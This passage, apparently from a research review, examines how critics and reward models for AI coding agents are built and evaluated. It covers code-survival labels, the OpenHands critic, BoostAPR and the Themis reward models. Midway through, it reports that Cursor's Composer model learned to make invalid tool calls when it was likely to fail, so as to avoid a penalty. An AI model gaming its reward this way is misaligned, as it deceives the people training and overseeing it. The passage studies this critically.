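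None of the trees predicted well. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, which may seem odd next to a 31% lower risk of breakage for Qwen. The two figures are compatible. Among the programs that Qwen broke, 59% were unhealthy, and among those it left working, 47% were. A predictor that knows only which group a program belongs to would therefore have an AUC of

0.5 + (0.59 − 0.47)/2 = 0.56.

A difference that is well worth knowing about on average can be nearly useless for ranking individual snapshots.

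In a regression with all three predictors, including length, a one-standard-deviation increase in CodeHealth (about 0.65 points) was associated with 20% to 40% higher odds that the program still worked. So the score contains at least some information besides length, which the review study could not establish.

Part of that information may be about the task rather than the code. Refactoring for maintainability takes more work on a messy program than on a tidy one, and larger edits break more programs. Among the programs that still worked after gpt-oss refactored them, CodeHealth rose in 82% of the unhealthy ones and 60% of the healthy ones. Claude Code made the most conservative edits of the seven, often just renaming variables and tidying the layout, and it broke very few programs in either group. A better test would be to request the same small feature in a messy and a tidy version of the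 same program, so that the amount of work didn't depend on how messy the program was.

### Forecasting which files will change

Unlike those two studies, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed code forward in time, tracking 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories until the end of 2025. Roughly half came from coding agents and half from people. The November 2026 version also tested whether a model could predict, on the day of the merge, which of the agents' files somebody would later change.

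Rahman and colleagues' model is a crude version of a snapshot critic. It represents each file by the frequency of up to 1,000 words and short phrases, ignoring where in the file they occur. The label is 1 if any later commit changed the file before the end of 2025 and 0 otherwise. The dataset had 6,661 files from 155 repositories, and developers or agents later changed 79.7% of the files. The team trained eight standard classifiers and tested them only on repositories absent from the training data.

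The best classifiers had an AUC of 0.70. A simple logistic regression using only file size and the number of times the file had changed in the previous three months reached 0.78. The result was similar when the data included files from human pull requests, with an AUC of 0.75 for the regression and 0.69 for the best classifiers.

The words that most influenced the predictions included "key", "model", "config" and "error", which Rahman and colleagues link to configuration and integration code. The classifier had apparently learned what sort of file tends to change, but not much about which parts of a file were weak. When the researchers used it to rank the individual lines in each file, it scored an AUC of 0.546 for predicting which ones would change, while ranking the lines by length scored 0.552.

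It was harder still to predict whether the files that did change would do so within a day, a week, a month or later. The researchers measured this with macro F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions for a period that are right) with recall (the share of files changed in that period that the model identifies) and averages the result over the four periods. Random guessing scores 0.25, and the best models scored 0.31. These models used facts about the project, such as the file's age and the number of open pull requests, rather than the code's contents. The most useful input was again how often the file had changed recently.

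These results are more a target for critics than a limit on them, because counting words discards almost everything that makes code easy or hard to change. A language model that follows the logic of a file has much more information to use. Rahman and colleagues also go too far in saying that the code's words "add nothing" to size and recent history. They compared a model based on words (AUC 0.70) with one based on size and recent history (AUC 0.78), but they don't report a combined model, and the information in the two could overlap completely or hardly at all. It is also unclear how much of the 0.78 comes from size, which a snapshot contains, and how much from recent changes, which it doesn't.

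### How measurement choices change the label

To predict later changes, researchers must define a change, and their results can depend on the definition. *Will It Survive?* mainly examines whether projects change agents' code sooner than human code. It reports a hazard ratio, which compares the two rates of change among lines that nobody has changed yet. A ratio of 0.8 means that, on any given day, an agent's line is 20% less likely to change than a human's. The ratio within repositories was 0.83 when every pull request had equal weight, so the agents' code lasted longer, but it was 0.91 and not distinguishable from 1 when every line had equal weight.

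The same three researchers then made these choices the subject of a separate paper. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, varied nine measurement choices on the same pull requests and ran 88 versions of the survival analysis. The results for Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, moved the most:

| How the researchers counted | Devin's hazard ratio against human code | 95% interval |
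|---|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Every block of added lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Every line, leaving out one huge pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Every line, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

One pull request explains most of this. It added 36,537 lines to one project, about 42% of all the lines from Devin, and only 4.8% of those lines had changed by the end of 2025. Devin's code therefore looks durable when analyzed by line, but less so by block, because its many small contributions then count for more and projects changed those quickly. The eight-month rule has a similar effect to analyzing by block, because it happens to exclude that pull request along with many others. Following the remaining pull requests for only five months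 gave almost the same ratio, 1.72, so the longer window itself made little difference.

Survival rates also depend on which edits count as an event. In one project, a commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass an automatic check. Only 17 of the edits changed the structure of the code, and the other 111 altered things like names and formatting. None of the lines survived if any edit counts, but 87% did if only structural edits count. A critic would learn to rate this code as terrible if trained on the first label and as fairly good if trained on the second.

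The biggest errors came from how researchers follow a line through a project's history. A simple method checks whether the text at line 40 is still the original. If somebody inserts a one-line comment at the top of the file, line 40 becomes line 41, and the method records a change that never happened. This method counted 64.5% of human lines as changed, while a method that follows each line as it moves counted 29.0% in the same sample. Rahman and colleagues checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes recorded by the simple method were real, compared with 99% for the other. About two in three "changed" labels would therefore be false in training data built with the simple method.

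Even the reason for a change is uncertain. The researchers re-ran an earlier study's comparison of how soon agent and human code needs a bug fix. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when keyword rules identified the bug fixes and 1.37 when a language model classified the commits. Neither differs significantly from 1, but they fall on opposite sides of it. The language models were more reliable than the keyword rules. Their labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other, while the keyword rules did much worse.

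The results for the other agents, mostly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, were less fragile. Of their 44 estimates, 42 fell below 1, so the conclusion that their code lasts at least as long as human code doesn't depend much on the method. Anyone building training data from repositories can save the raw events, with the date, commit and kind of edit for every line, then compute the label in several ways and check whether the critic's ranking of snapshots changes.

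### Modification is not the same as cost

Suppose that a laboratory settles all these questions and can say exactly which lines changed and when. It still wouldn't have a label for maintenance cost. For a given period,

total cost = number of changes × average cost of a change.

Survival measures how soon or how often code changes, not how much work each change takes. For example, a shop might have one module that lists its delivery companies and another that calculates refunds. Staff update the delivery module 24 times a year, and each update takes half an hour, for a total of 12 hours. Developers change the refund module only twice a year, but each change takes 15 hours because nobody understands the code, for a total of 30 hours. A critic trained on survival would rank the delivery module as worse, even though the refund module takes more work.

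Useful code gets changed because people want more from it. In *Will It Survive?*, 38% of the commits that changed agents' code were improvements, new features or documentation, and 36% were bug fixes. The study also used keyword rules to sort these commits, so the figures are rough. If the search tool's general interface works well, its list of languages will grow, and each addition will count against the interface.

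Bad code can survive for years. A function that nothing calls may remain until someone deletes the whole file. Code that programmers are afraid to change also tends to last, and they may write awkward workarounds elsewhere to avoid touching it. The cost of that code then shows up in the history of other files.

Many recorded changes took almost no effort. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that about 19% of edits to line content changed only whitespace, and 29% of the changes to Devin's lines were whole-file deletions. A deletion can mean that the code was a failure, that the project dropped the feature, or that a developer replaced a prototype as planned.

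Survival up to the merge, the training label that Wang, Chen and colleagues use for their critic, avoids some of this because it covers a short period of work on one task. After the merge, everything else that happens to a project can affect the code.

Records of effort would be a better source of labels, but repositories contain few of them, and those they do contain are hard to predict. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used only what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, such as its description, its size and the popularity of the project. Their models predicted acceptance with an F1 score above 0.95, but predicted the number of review comments and the time to merge only modestly well. They suggest that these depend heavily on how busy the reviewers are and how each team works. A slow merge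 may therefore reflect a reviewer's absence rather than difficult code.

The number of changes is still worth predicting, because maintenance cost is that number multiplied by the cost per change. The project's history is a better source for this prediction than a code snapshot, so the critic only has to estimate the cost per change.

### The minimum test for a critic

File size and recent history take seconds to collect from any repository. A maintenance-cost critic is worth its training bill only if it improves on them, which developers can check with two equations. The baseline is

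log(cost of next change) = a + b₁ log(lines) + b₂ log(1 + recent changes),

and the alternative adds the critic's output *f(s)*:

log(cost of next change) = a + b₁ log(lines) + b₂ log(1 + recent changes) + b₃ f(s).

The developers fit both equations on one set of repositories and compare their errors on another. If adding the critic's score doesn't reduce the errors, the score adds nothing useful beyond size and history, even if its accuracy alone is high. To predict whether a file will change at all, they can put the log-odds of a change on the left side of each equation and compare AUCs. The AUC to beat is 0.78 on data like that of Rahman and colleagues.

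CodeHealth has already failed an easier version of this test. The association disappeared when the review study adjusted only for file size and change size, not for recent history, on the same pull requests it used to fit the equation.

As with benchmark problems, whole repositories have to stay out of training. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of files from two projects, and that developers later change 90% of the files in one and 50% in the other. A model could learn to recognise the projects from the names of the libraries they import and learn nothing else. Among the files that changed, 64% come from the busier project, and among those that did not, 17% do. On new files from the same two projects, the model would have an AUC of

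0.5 + (0.64 − 0.17)/2 ≈ 0.74.

Its predictions for files from a third project would be no better than chance. Pansuriya and colleagues describe splitting their data by outcome but not by repository, so their models may have gained some accuracy this way.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had both problems in their pilot studies. In one pilot, CodeHealth had a correlation of −0.68 with the reviewers' token use, but nearly all the healthy pull requests were small. In the next, the correlation disappeared, but 12 of the 13 unhealthy pull requests came from a single repository. That repository supplied 39% of the available pull requests, so even a large random sample would have come mostly from a few projects. For the main study, they capped the number of pull requests from each repository.

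The margin of error also has to reflect the number of repositories, not the number of files or lines. In one of the Devin comparisons, treating all 644,177 lines as independent gave a standard error of 0.008 for the log hazard ratio. Accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together raised it to 0.38, nearly 50 times as much. When lines were treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that projects changed Devin's code significantly sooner than human code. Only 3 did after the correction, no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random. Similarly, if a critic beats the baseline by two points of AUC on a million lines from twenty projects, the difference may be due to chance.

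The right baseline depends on what the critic is for. If a team wants to know which of its existing files to clean up, it has the size and history of each file, so the critic should be compared against a baseline that uses both. If an agent has written eight patches for the same request, history is little help in choosing between them, because they mostly touch the same files. The patches do differ in length, so the critic has to do better than picking the shortest one that passes the tests.

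## Critics trained on delayed outcomes of coding work

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a critic trained on the results of several rounds of maintenance. The many models that evaluate coding agents assess whether the agent finished the job. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) sorts 26 such systems by whether they use only the final patch or also how the agent produced it, and by whether and how their developers trained them. None of its categories covers what happens to the code later. The paper's own verifier predicts whether an agent's patch passed its tests, and is right 78% of the time on a test set where always answering "yes" would be right 66% of the time.

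A few systems learn from events after the agent stops, or forecast a result that is not yet known. A maintenance-cost critic could reuse parts of them.

### Incidents, defects and edits that last

Meta's Diff Risk Score takes a code change and some facts about it as input, which is close to what a snapshot critic uses. Its label, a production incident, also arrives late. Meta reports that during one partner event in 2024, the score let developers ship over 10,000 changes that a code freeze would have blocked, with minimal impact on production. *DRS-OSS* (2025) is an open-source counterpart that uses a language model to predict from a commit's message and changes whether the commit will introduce a defect, but neither system's label measures how much work the next feature takes.

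The company behind the Cursor code editor instead trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, edits by the updated model persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so training this fast can't pick up a design flaw that only causes trouble months later.

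### How the OpenHands critic gets its labels

The most relevant system is the critic that Wang and colleagues built for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They trained it partly on what happened to the agent's code in real projects.

The first step is to cut each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a user message and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. If a user asks for a search tool, then a bug fix, then tests, that makes three segments. The data contain 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations.

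The outcomes come from pull requests. If a project merges a pull request, every segment that contributed to it gets a positive merge label, even if a later segment overwrote all its work. Code survival gives each segment its own score:

survival = (lines from the segment's commits that are in the final merged change) / (all lines that those commits added or modified).

If 90 of the 120 lines written in a segment are in the final change, the segment has a survival of 0.75. The calculation matches lines by file path, type of change and text, so a line moved to another file would count as lost.

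To link commits to segments, the researchers searched the output of the agent's commands for evidence that it had created a commit, and left doubtful cases unlabelled. Only 5,349 segments (4%) have a survival label and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. The missing labels are not random, because a segment in which the agent committed nothing can't have a survival label. Gaps like this become a problem if a model trains against the score. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, and Jackson and colleagues found that Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty.

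### Learning from the other 96%

Wang and colleagues defined 24 rubric features to make use of the unlabelled segments. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, repeating a failed action or adding functionality nobody asked for. Nine describe the user's reply, including the user's mood and whether they ask the agent to undo something, and the last two cover infrastructure failures. OpenAI's o3 model annotated every segment with these features. Its input included the user's next message, if there was one, but never the outcome of the pull request.

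The critic itself is a small language model with four billion parameters. It predicts the rubric features and the outcome together, and in outline its training minimises

error on the rubric features (all segments) + error on the outcome (labelled segments only).

Training on a segment with an unknown outcome can still help the network recognise an agent that ignored a failing test, which it can also use to predict survival. The trained critic takes about 1.1 seconds per segment, compared with 17 for o3, although the researchers timed this on only ten segments. It predicts o3's labels with an average AUC of 0.78.

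The features predict test results much better than they predict real outcomes. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects, attempts with too little testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than the rest, but in real use the difference was one point. The clearest warning sign in real use was a user asking the agent to remove or undo work, which was associated with a 13-point drop.

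Scope creep, where the agent adds unrequested features, was associated with a 4-point *higher* success rate in real use. This is worrying for using such labels to predict maintenance cost, because someone has to maintain every extra feature, but a feature counts as good work if the reviewer leaves it in.

### Why it is not a snapshot critic

The OpenHands critic reads the agent's trace, the record of its messages, commands and edits. If two agents write identical search tools, but one runs all the tests and the other repeats the same steps without progress before finishing, the critic may well score them differently. That is reasonable for catching bad work, because a chaotic session is a sign that something may be wrong. But a developer who adds Java support next year starts from the same files either way, so the maintenance cost is the same.

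The critic also keeps only the last 64,000 tokens of a trace. More than a tenth of the real traces are longer than that and lose their beginning, which can include the user's request.

Survival is measured only up to the merge, so a hardcoded search tool and one with a general interface both score the maximum of 1.0 if the reviewer accepts them without changes.

### Transfer to real projects and to other models

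Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the critic and tested them on held-out real segments and on attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at SWE-bench tasks. The last three columns of the table give the gain over picking an attempt at random, in percentage points, on tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Training | AUC on real survival | Best of 4, Sonnet | Best of 4, Opus | Best of 8, both models |
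|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival, no rubrics | 0.65 | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival and rubrics, positive if every line survives | 0.69 | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival and rubrics, positive if at least half survive | 0.54 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival and rubrics, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the top row that benchmark training doesn't transfer to real work. That would count against training a maintenance-cost critic on labels from small benchmark programs. But the benchmark-only critic also chose worse than chance on SWE-bench, where the tasks resemble its training data, so it may be a poor critic in general. It had 4,238 training examples, and Shum and colleagues' reward models became unreliable below about 5,000. The critic was also trained to predict passing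 tests but tested on predicting survival in unfamiliar projects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new label from the effect of the new projects.

The 0.69 in the third row also needs caution, because it is the best of three rubric-supervised versions on the test set and the other two barely beat chance. With 1,083 test segments, sampling error alone is about 0.03 either way. The real margin is wider, because the full test set of 1,547 segments comes from only 386 conversations. The improvement over the version without rubrics (0.65) could therefore be luck.

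Without rubrics, the critic was the best at choosing among Sonnet's attempts but did worse than chance on Opus's. It had presumably learned patterns that go with success for Sonnet but not for Opus. The best rubric-supervised version helped less on Sonnet but improved the choices for both models. Wang and colleagues describe this as a benefit of rubric supervision in general, but the version in the fourth row lost 1.2 points on Opus. At most 148 tasks had mixed results, so a gain of 2.6 points is four tasks or fewer. Both models also come from the same company and ran in the same agent software, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

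Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) report much wider transfer in *Steer, Don't Solve*, where a single critic improved the success rates of six agent models by 5.6 to 16.0 points. However, their critic writes advice for the agent every few steps, and it learned by imitating a stronger model's advice, whether or not the task succeeded. Advice may transfer between agents more easily than a numerical score because an agent can ignore advice that makes no sense.

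AUC was also a poor guide to how well a critic chooses among attempts. On the SWE-bench attempts, the second, third and fifth versions in the table all had an AUC of 0.62, yet their gains with eight attempts were +5.7, +15.9 and −12.3. A likely reason is that AUC mostly compares attempts at different tasks, so a critic scores well if it predicts which tasks are easy, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task. Anyone who builds a maintenance-cost critic to rank patches should therefore measure its accuracy on patches for the same request.

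### What the scores are good for

Choosing among eight attempts, the best version picked a successful one on 73.8% of the 148 mixed tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, including those where the choice makes no difference, it raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

The 15.9-point gain is far larger than the gains on Sonnet or Opus alone. Each model produced four of the eight attempts, so much of the gain may come from the critic recognising which model was more likely to succeed. That is useful to a team that runs both models, but the result is little evidence of how well the critic can rank one agent's patches.

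Wang and colleagues also used the critic to stop early, accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. This took an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight, and they report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection. The benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points on the same measure, even though it chose worse than chance. Most of the reported gain therefore probably has little to do with telling good attempts from bad ones.

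The critic was less useful for selecting training data. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways and tested it on the 500 tasks:

| Training segments | Tasks solved | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.6% | |
| Random | 46.2% | −0.4 |
| Highest critic scores | 47.8% | +1.2 |
| Every line observed to survive | 50.4% | +3.8 |

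The critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model, which is well within the noise. Selecting by observed survival solved 19 more. Wang and colleagues treat that as a rough upper limit on what a better critic could achieve, but only segments with committed code have survival labels, while the critic chose from all segments, including some where the agent committed nothing. Selecting labelled segments at random would show how much of the 3.8 points comes simply from choosing segments with committed code.

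### Is survival a better label than merging?

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.69 for a critic trained on survival and 0.58 for one trained on merging. It concludes that survival is the stronger training signal, but the comparison doesn't show this, because each critic was predicting its own label, and on a different number of segments.

The comparison also depends on the rubrics. Without them, the AUCs are 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging, a difference far smaller than the sampling error. Adding rubrics raised the survival AUC to 0.69 in one version out of three and lowered the merging AUC to 0.58. So the headline gap mostly reflects how the rubrics interacted with each label.

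The SWE-bench results are better evidence for survival, since critics trained on either label face the same tasks. Without rubrics, the survival critic picked a successful attempt 63.6% of the time and the merge critic 57.1%, a difference of about ten tasks. With rubrics, the figures were 73.8% and 72.1%, a difference of two or three tasks. The survival critics also had about half as many labelled training segments (4,266 against 8,203). Survival is probably at least as good a label for predicting whether a patch works, but success here means passing tests straight away, so the results don't show which label would better predict maintenance cost.

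A fair comparison would need no new data. All 1,547 test segments have merge labels, and 1,083 also have survival labels, so the researchers could score both critics on those 1,083 segments against both outcomes.

### Predicting the result before the work is finished

A maintenance-cost critic has to forecast a result that lies several changes ahead. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, study a shorter forecast of the same kind, predicting from an agent's unfinished attempt whether the final patch will pass its tests. The quantity they want is

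V(h) = the probability that the finished attempt passes, given the work so far, *h*.

This is a value function like the one for maintenance cost, with a partial attempt in place of the snapshot. They don't train a network to estimate it. For each task, a language model compares several partial attempts side by side and writes a checklist that fits the task and the stage of the work. It can draw on lessons from earlier tasks whose results are known. A judge then gives every attempt a score on each item, and the total is the weighted average

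score(h) = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where *r* is the score on an item and *w* is the item's weight.

Yao and colleagues prove that the score can differ from V without harm if the error is the same for every attempt at a task. To choose the best attempt, only the order of the scores matters. A maintenance-cost critic could likewise choose among eight patches for the search tool without predicting whether the next change will cost $2 or $20.

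The method judged partial attempts after at most 60 steps and reached a success rate of 67.6% with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 71.4% with Qwen 3.6 27B. The best alternative, which read complete attempts, reached 63.4% and 69.4%, and random choice reached 58.6% and 64.5%. Another alternative, an "OpenHands Critic", did about as well as chance, but it was a 2025 model that OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes as trained on unit-test results. Yao and colleagues also tried the 24 rubric features, but only as a checklist for an untrained judge. Neither result tests the 2026 critic.

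The scores then served as a training reward. A smaller model trained on attempts cut off after 40 steps solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts and real test results. Training on the shortened attempts used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the finished attempts used to build the checklists. The score matched the tests on which of two attempts was better in only 60.9% of cases, counting ties as disagreements. A reward can evidently be wrong often and still be useful in training, at least over a short run, if its errors aren't all in the same direction.

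The main attraction for a maintenance-cost critic is that labels would take less work to produce. A laboratory could run two later changes instead of five and forecast the results of the other three, and it could skip pairs of snapshots that a judge can't tell apart. The checklists would need replacing, however. Yao and colleagues sorted 1,891 checklist items and found that almost all concerned diagnosing the problem, writing the fix or checking it. Only 0.3% concerned other, nonfunctional risks, which would presumably include ease of later change.

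In their transfer test on a sample of 100 tasks, lessons from the stronger model (Qwen) raised the weaker model's success rate by one or two points, while lessons from the weaker model lowered the stronger one's by five to seven. A maintenance-cost critic would usually have to transfer from weaker agents to stronger ones, the direction that lowered success here, because the agents that maintain code next year will be stronger than the ones that supplied the labels.

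### Scoring the patch alone

In March 2026, OpenHands said that a second layer of checks would catch problems in the patch itself. Wang and Smith (2026) presented this layer in May in *The Verification Stack*. It consisted of one agent that reviews code using a detailed checklist and another that runs the software. Neither agent is a critic trained on outcomes. Wang and Smith judge the reviewing agent partly by how many of its suggestions end up in the merged change, so this measure also does not cover what happens after the merge.

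A trained model that reads only the patch does exist, in a system for repairing bugs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BoostAPR*, generated four patches for each bug, ran the tests, and trained a scorer with seven billion parameters to predict the result from the changed lines and a little surrounding text. The target for each patch is

target = credit for applying cleanly + credit for the share of tests passed − a penalty for large edits.

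The training loss has two parts:

loss = λ × (score − target)² + w × [−log σ(score of better patch − score of worse patch)].

The squared term keeps the scores close to the targets. The other term shrinks as the better patch's score rises further above the other's, because the function σ turns the gap into a number between 0 and 1. The constant λ balances the two terms, and *w* gives more weight to pairs whose targets are far apart.

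To see why both terms help, suppose that later agents succeed on 50% of changes to the hardcoded search tool and 67% of changes to the version with a general interface. A critic that predicts 60% and 58% has small squared errors (0.010 and 0.008), but it ranks the worse tool higher. The ranking term is 0.70 for these predictions and would fall to 0.61 if the critic got the order and the gap right. A critic trained only on ranking could give the tools scores of 3 and 5, which are in the right order but can't be read as success rates. In BoostAPR, the final model solved 40.7% of SWE-bench tasks with the combined loss, 39.2% with only the squared term and 38.8% with only the ranking term.

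This loss would suit a maintenance-cost critic well, since some users need a cost estimate and others only a ranking. The label should omit the penalty for large edits, which assumes that smaller edits are better. A critic trained with that penalty would favour small patches whatever happened to them later. Agents' patches in *SWE-CI* already tended to be smaller than the human developers'.

Choosing the critic's input is harder. Li and colleagues got their best result by giving the scorer only the patch. When the input also included the bug report, the final model solved 39.4% of tasks, and with the full context it solved 38.9%. They suspect that the extra information let the scorer recognise easy bugs instead of judging the fix. But a maintenance-cost critic needs the surrounding code. A patch that adds a second checker for search filters may look neat on its own, and the critic can detect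 the duplication only if its input includes the existing checker. Training on pairs of patches for the same request, as in the labelling procedure for benchmarks, would be a better way than hiding the context to stop the critic from learning which requests are easy.

On held-out patches, the scorer had an AUC of 0.891, far above the OpenHands critic's 0.69. But the scorer was predicting test results available within minutes, and the held-out patches came from the same kind of model as its training patches.

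### Transfer tests that nobody has reported

The most useful experiment would be to track the code from the OpenHands segments after it is merged. Wang and colleagues already have the critic's scores, and anyone could record what later changes to the code involved in the public projects. The critic would have to beat the size-and-history baseline from Rahman and colleagues. The researchers would also need to try several ways of tracking lines, since Rahman and colleagues left the effect of that choice on forecasts to a future study.

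A second experiment would retrain the critic on the same labels using only the code, without the trace. The AUC might stay near 0.69 or drop towards 0.5. A large drop would mean that the critic relies mostly on how agents and users behave, and that a snapshot critic would have to be developed more or less from scratch.

Nobody has yet tested a critic on a change of maintainer either. Researchers could train one on later changes by one agent and test it on the same changes made by a stronger agent and by people. They could start with the paired episodes from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* and have the critic predict whether the developers' code or the agent's leads to less trouble. If they ran each starting point ten times instead of once, and used only snapshots that pass their old tests, they would learn whether the critic can predict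 anything that the tests don't already reveal.

The code being scored also needs to come from more sources. The OpenHands comparison covers two models from one company, and Hu and Chong trained and tested their verifier on attempts by a single model. The OpenHands critic without rubrics performed very well at first but did badly on code from Opus, so a critic trained only on one agent's code could fail just as badly on code from the next release.

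## Tests of whether reward models and LLM judges respond to appearance

Critics trained on later outcomes are slow and expensive to build, so a team that wants a maintainability score today will probably prompt an existing language model to grade the code or use an existing reward model trained on preferences. Prompted judges are already common. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, of which one appeared in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in 2025 up to August. In a survey it cites, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge.

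Neither kind of scorer learns from what later changes cost, so both could end up rewarding appearance features. Here is a piece of the search tool:

```python
def load(path):
    x = path.split(".")[-1]
    if x == "py":
        return parse_python(path)
    if x == "js":
        return parse_javascript(path)
    return None
```

And here is the same code after some polishing:

```python
def load(path):
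    # Clean, extensible design: new languages plug in easily.
    file_extension = path.split(".")[-1]
    if file_extension == "py":
        return parse_python(path)
    if file_extension == "js":
        return parse_javascript(path)
    return None
```

The two functions behave identically. The comment claims an advantage that doesn't exist, because adding Java takes the same two new lines in either version. The longer variable name might help a reader a little. A good critic would rate the second version the same or only slightly better.

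### How Themis learns from cleanup commits

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on more than 350,000 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. The models can score code on functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion of readability and maintainability.

Each pair has a preferred version and a rejected one. For readability and maintainability, the pairs come mainly from public commits, which Paul and colleagues select as follows:

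1. Collect commits that change a single file in an openly licensed repository.
2. Search them for terms such as "clean up", "code smell", "reduce nest" and "technical debt", then train a small classifier on the results to find more commits like these.
3. Keep only commits that belong to merged pull requests and that nobody reverted.
4. Have several language models read the old file, the new file and the commit message, and rate from 1 to 5 how far the change improves this criterion. Discard commits with mixed or unclear purposes.
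5. Have a language model write a request that either version of the file could answer. The new file becomes the preferred answer and the old file the rejected one.

With *r₁* as the score of the preferred code and *r₀* as the score of the rejected code, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₀) − λ log p(preferred code) + μ(r₁ + r₀)².

The first term is the same ranking loss that BoostAPR uses. The second keeps the network good at predicting the preferred code itself, which discourages it from relying on narrow tricks, and the third keeps the scores centred on zero. (The paper prints the third term with the opposite sign, which would push scores away from zero, so this is presumably a misprint.)

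This loss does not account for the size of a benefit. If the ranking term acted alone, the gap between two scores would settle at the log-odds that developers prefer one version to the other. Suppose developers choose consistent formatting in 99% of pairs but choose to split up a tangled function in only 75%, because they sometimes merge functions back together. The gap would be about 4.6 for the formatting and 1.1 for the split, so the formatting would raise the score about four times as much, even if it saved no work and the split saved days.

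Themis's instructions also mention appearance directly. Their four examples of good practice for this criterion are descriptive names, consistent formatting, modular code, and comments where necessary. Of these, only modular code is mainly about structure.

### Accuracy on two sets of pairs

Paul and colleagues report how often each model gives the preferred version the higher score. Their test for this criterion combines 1,371 cleanup commits with 128 Python fixes from an earlier benchmark, whose creators verified the fixes with CodeQL, a code-checking tool.

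| Model | Cleanup commits | CodeQL fixes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 0.6 billion parameters | 80.0% | 65.6% | 78.8% |
| Themis, 1.7 billion | 82.4% | 55.5% | 80.1% |
| Themis, 4 billion | 86.7% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 88.4% | 60.9% | 86.1% |
| Themis, 14 billion | 89.8% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Themis, 32 billion | 90.2% | 59.4% | 87.6% |
| Best other reward model (Athene, 70 billion) | 77.5% | 53.9% | 75.5% |

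The combined figure obscures a large difference in accuracy between the cleanup commits and the CodeQL fixes. The cleanup commits in the test come from different repositories and a later period than the training commits, but the same procedure selected both. On the 128 pairs from CodeQL fixes, the smallest model gets 84 right and the largest, over 50 times its size, gets 76. Guessing would get 64. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models on the CodeQL fixes means little, but the gap between 59% on those fixes and 90% on the cleanup commits is real.

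Themis has evidently learned what this selection procedure counts as a cleanup, and this transfers poorly to another definition of maintainability. The CodeQL labels aren't necessarily better, since a fix that silences a warning may not save anyone work either.

Paul and colleagues don't report results for this criterion by language. Across all five criteria combined, the largest model's accuracy ranges from 89.7% for C++ to 95.2% for Java, so there is no sign that it works in only a few languages.

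Paul and colleagues also trained the eight-billion-parameter model on readability and maintainability pairs alone, and its accuracy on that criterion fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. They take the drop as a sign that learning one criterion helps with the others. It might also reflect the smaller amount of data, or cleanup commits that fix bugs too. They note that readability and maintainability improvements often coincide with changes in what the code does.

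Themis's robustness test uses pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, altered to try to fool a judge. The largest model chose the correct solution 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, and the smallest 50% to 53%, which is about chance. Resistance to manipulation seems to improve with size. But the test covers only correctness, which can still be checked by running the altered code. No such test exists for Themis's maintainability scores, and no documented training run has used them as a reward.

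### What a cleanup commit records

A cleanup commit shows that a developer thought the new version was better at the time and that the project accepted it, but not whether the next feature took less time to build. If a developer splits one function into six and the next programmer spends an afternoon jumping between them, the commit is still labeled an improvement. Discarding reverted commits takes some later evidence into account, but it removes only the changes that somebody disliked enough to undo.

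The selection also excludes some of the most valuable cleanups. In the example of the shop with its discount rule in forty files, moving the rule to one place would edit all forty, so a dataset of single-file commits can't contain that change. Paul and colleagues also drop training samples longer than 4,096 tokens, which removes many of the long files on which reviewing agents used the most tokens in the CodeHealth study. The remaining changes are mostly local, and Paul and colleagues describe the cleanup test set as "code stylistic improvements".

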